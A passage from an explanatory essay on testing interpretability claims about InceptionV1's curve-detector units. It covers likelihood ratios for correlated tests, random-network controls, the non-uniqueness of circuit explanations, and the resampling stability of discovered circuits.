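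The hand sorting of photographs for 3b:379 sampled every level of activation, so it meets this part of the standard. But all the photographs came from ImageNet. To follow Bolukbasi and colleagues' main recommendation, a researcher would repeat the sorting on other collections, such as photographs of places, aerial photographs or paintings. The drawn curves are a partial substitute because they don't come from ImageNet.

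### How much agreement is worth

The circuits group relied on many methods telling the same story. A likelihood ratio expresses how much one such test adds. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

LR = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

To update a belief, we multiply the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If a true claim always passes a certain test and a false one passes 20% of the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2 = 5. Passing three such tests has a combined ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, but only if passing one test doesn't change a false claim's chances of passing the others.

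If the same fault fools two of the tests, a false claim that passes one will always pass the other. The second test then adds nothing, and the total is 5 × 5 = 25. There are also cases in between. Suppose a shared fault fools both tests 10% of the time, and separate faults account for the rest of each test's 20%. When the shared fault is absent, each test passes a false claim one time in nine, so both pass with probability

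0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111

The pair has a ratio of 9 instead of 25, and the three tests together have a ratio of 45. The table shows the effect on someone who starts with odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%, that the claim is true:

| Relation between the three tests | Combined ratio | Probability after all three pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 125 | 93% |
| Two share half their false passes | 45 | 82% |
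| Two are always fooled together | 25 | 71% |
| All three are always fooled together | 5 | 33% |

The visualization of a curve detector and the attribution pictures are close to the third row, because the same optimizer made both. The drawn curves and the hand-built network are also connected, though less obviously, because the group compared the hand-built units with the trained ones on drawn curves. If clean drawings on plain backgrounds misrepresent how the trained units behave, both arguments are weaker. The hand sorting depends on neither the optimizer nor the drawings.

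A likelihood ratio also depends on the rival claim. A clock detector and a curve detector are about equally likely to respond strongly to photographs full of clocks, so those responses have a ratio of about 1 for "curve" against "clock", and a hundred more would leave the combined ratio at about 1. A strong response to a bare arc has a much higher ratio, because a clock detector would probably not respond to it.

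The value of 5 is invented, and nobody knows the real ratios for the seven arguments, though they could be measured to some extent. Jonas and Kording suggest testing analysis methods on systems whose workings are already known, and the circuits group's hand-built network is one. Researchers who didn't know its design could apply the same toolkit to it, and to networks altered to mislead, and count how often each test accepts a false label.

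### Controls for chance

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have called for controls that the 2020 circuits articles mostly lack. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people in social situations while its brain was scanned. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

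The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, usually one with random weights, and see whether the analysis still produces an explanation. Such controls have exposed problems with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos describe tests in which many of these methods produced nearly the same highlights after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones.

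For the curve detectors, a researcher could make 20 copies of InceptionV1 with random weights, show each the drawn curves, and count the units in mixed3b that look like curve detectors. If none of the 20 copies had as many as the trained network, the p-value would be 1/21, or just under 0.05. The count matters because a test that wrongly passes 5% of units would find 24 "curve detectors" by chance among the 480 units in mixed3b, more than the ten that the group reported.

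It is very unlikely that the ten are accidents of this kind. Chance would not space their preferred orientations around the circle, or arrange their weights to match. Two narrower controls would probably be more informative:

- Randomize only the weights into mixed3b and keep the trained layers before it. Mixed3a already contains early curve detectors, so even a random mixture of its units might respond to curves to some extent. The result would show how much of the tuning mixed3b adds.
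- Replace the mixed3b units with random combinations of them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did in BERT. If the combinations had equally clean tuning curves, there would be little reason to single out the units.

*Dead Salmons* also notes that more data cannot fix a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim. The controls are for claims that someone wants to confirm, and the paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualizations for exploration but not confirmation.

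### Several explanations for one behaviour

Comparison with a random network can rule out chance, but it can't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 explanations in all.

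When they repeated the experiment with other small networks, none had exactly one interpretation of this kind, and larger networks tended to have more. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for InceptionV1, whose units have to serve a thousand categories. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, so more realistic data doesn't remove the problem.

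The importance of other possible mechanisms depends on the claim. Anyone can test whether 3b:379 fires for curves by measuring its responses, however many mechanisms could produce them. But to claim that the network computes curves from lines and early curve detectors in a particular way, one has to consider other mechanisms. The hand-built network shows that one mechanism works, much as each of the 85 circuits does.

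Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough. For researchers who do want a unique explanation, they point to validation by several complementary criteria, which is close to what the circuits group did. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence allows. For the curve circuit, this might mean claiming only what those explanations share, perhaps that early curve units excite later ones along the tangent, and leaving the role of the many small weights open.

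Even a single method can give different answers when the data change slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested programs that search language models for circuits. They reran each search on 100 resamples of each dataset, drawn at random with replacement. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is intersection over union counted in connections instead of pixels. Two circuits with 20 connections each that share 18 have an index of 18/22, or about 0.82.

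Across models and tasks, the average index was 0.56. The choice of method also mattered. In one task, a different combination of settings produced a circuit with an index of only 0.086 when compared with the typical circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8.

The curve circuit is less exposed to this problem, because the group read fixed weights that don't depend on a sample of photographs. But the 55% share of 3b:379's activation that comes from curves is an estimate from about 800 photographs. The same resampling could give that estimate a range using only the existing labels. If the range extended five points in each direction, it would reach 50%, and "mostly curves" would be in doubt.

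### Matching tests to claims

"Curve detector" can stand for several claims, and each could fail in a different way. Here X is curves, but the same tests apply to whiskers or dog heads:

| Claim | Result that would count against it | Place of feature visualization |
|---|---|---|
| This image drives the unit | The unit fires no more for it than for ordinary photographs | Enough by itself |
| The unit responds mostly to X in natural images | X supplies less than half the activation in a sample from the whole range | Suggests what X might be |
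| The unit responds only to X | Some other kind of image reliably excites the unit | Can refute the claim but not confirm it |
| The network uses the unit for X | Removing the unit affects X no more than removing a random unit does | Suggests names for later units |

The claim that an image drives a unit needs little testing, because the optimizer measures the activation at every step. A researcher can still check that the activation survives small shifts of the image and exceeds what photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues' donut passes this test, so passing it is weak evidence that a unit's label is correct.

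A researcher who claims that a unit responds "mostly" to curves has to specify whether they are counting photographs or activation. They also have to define a curve, because the 55% for 3b:379 includes imperfect ones. Ideally, they would make both choices before looking at the results, have a second person label the photographs, and repeat the test on another dataset. They can use a visualization to choose the label, but its resemblance to the label doesn't count as a test result.

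Taken literally, the claim that a unit responds "only" to curves is false for practically any unit, because an unrestricted optimizer can produce noise that excites it strongly but contains no visible curve. The claim becomes reasonable when it is limited to natural images and states how common exceptions could be. If a researcher examined 300 random photographs that excite a unit and every one contained a curve, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such photographs are exceptions, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Unit 3b:379 is far from this standard, with 45% of its activation outside the two curve groups, even if labelling errors explain much of the gap.

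Visualization is more useful here than its critics might expect, because an image can reveal an exception without being typical of what excites the unit. A researcher could optimize an image to excite 3b:379 while keeping the early curve detectors in mixed3a silent. If the image showed fur, the next step would be to test photographs of fur. If it showed nothing recognizable, that would be weak evidence for the claim, since the optimizer might have missed an exception.

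The claim that the network uses a unit for curves needs an intervention, such as removing the unit or editing its weights. The damage should be concentrated on images that contain the feature, as in Leavitt and Morcos's strong hypothesis. A negative result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may do the same job. *Dead Salmons* describes language models in which removing a component changed little because other pathways compensated. In InceptionV1, the double curve detectors might compensate for the ten units, so a researcher should also remove both groups together.

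*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure if researchers are to use a claim to find and fix a fault in a model. The curve detectors partly meet the first requirement, since the ten units recur in Gorton's features but may be samples of one continuous curve representation. On predicting interventions, the group has a detailed theory of the weights but has not reported editing them to test it. Clear criteria would require a threshold set in advance, such as the largest drop allowed in 3b:379's response to an arc after researchers delete all its inputs except those from lines and early curves.
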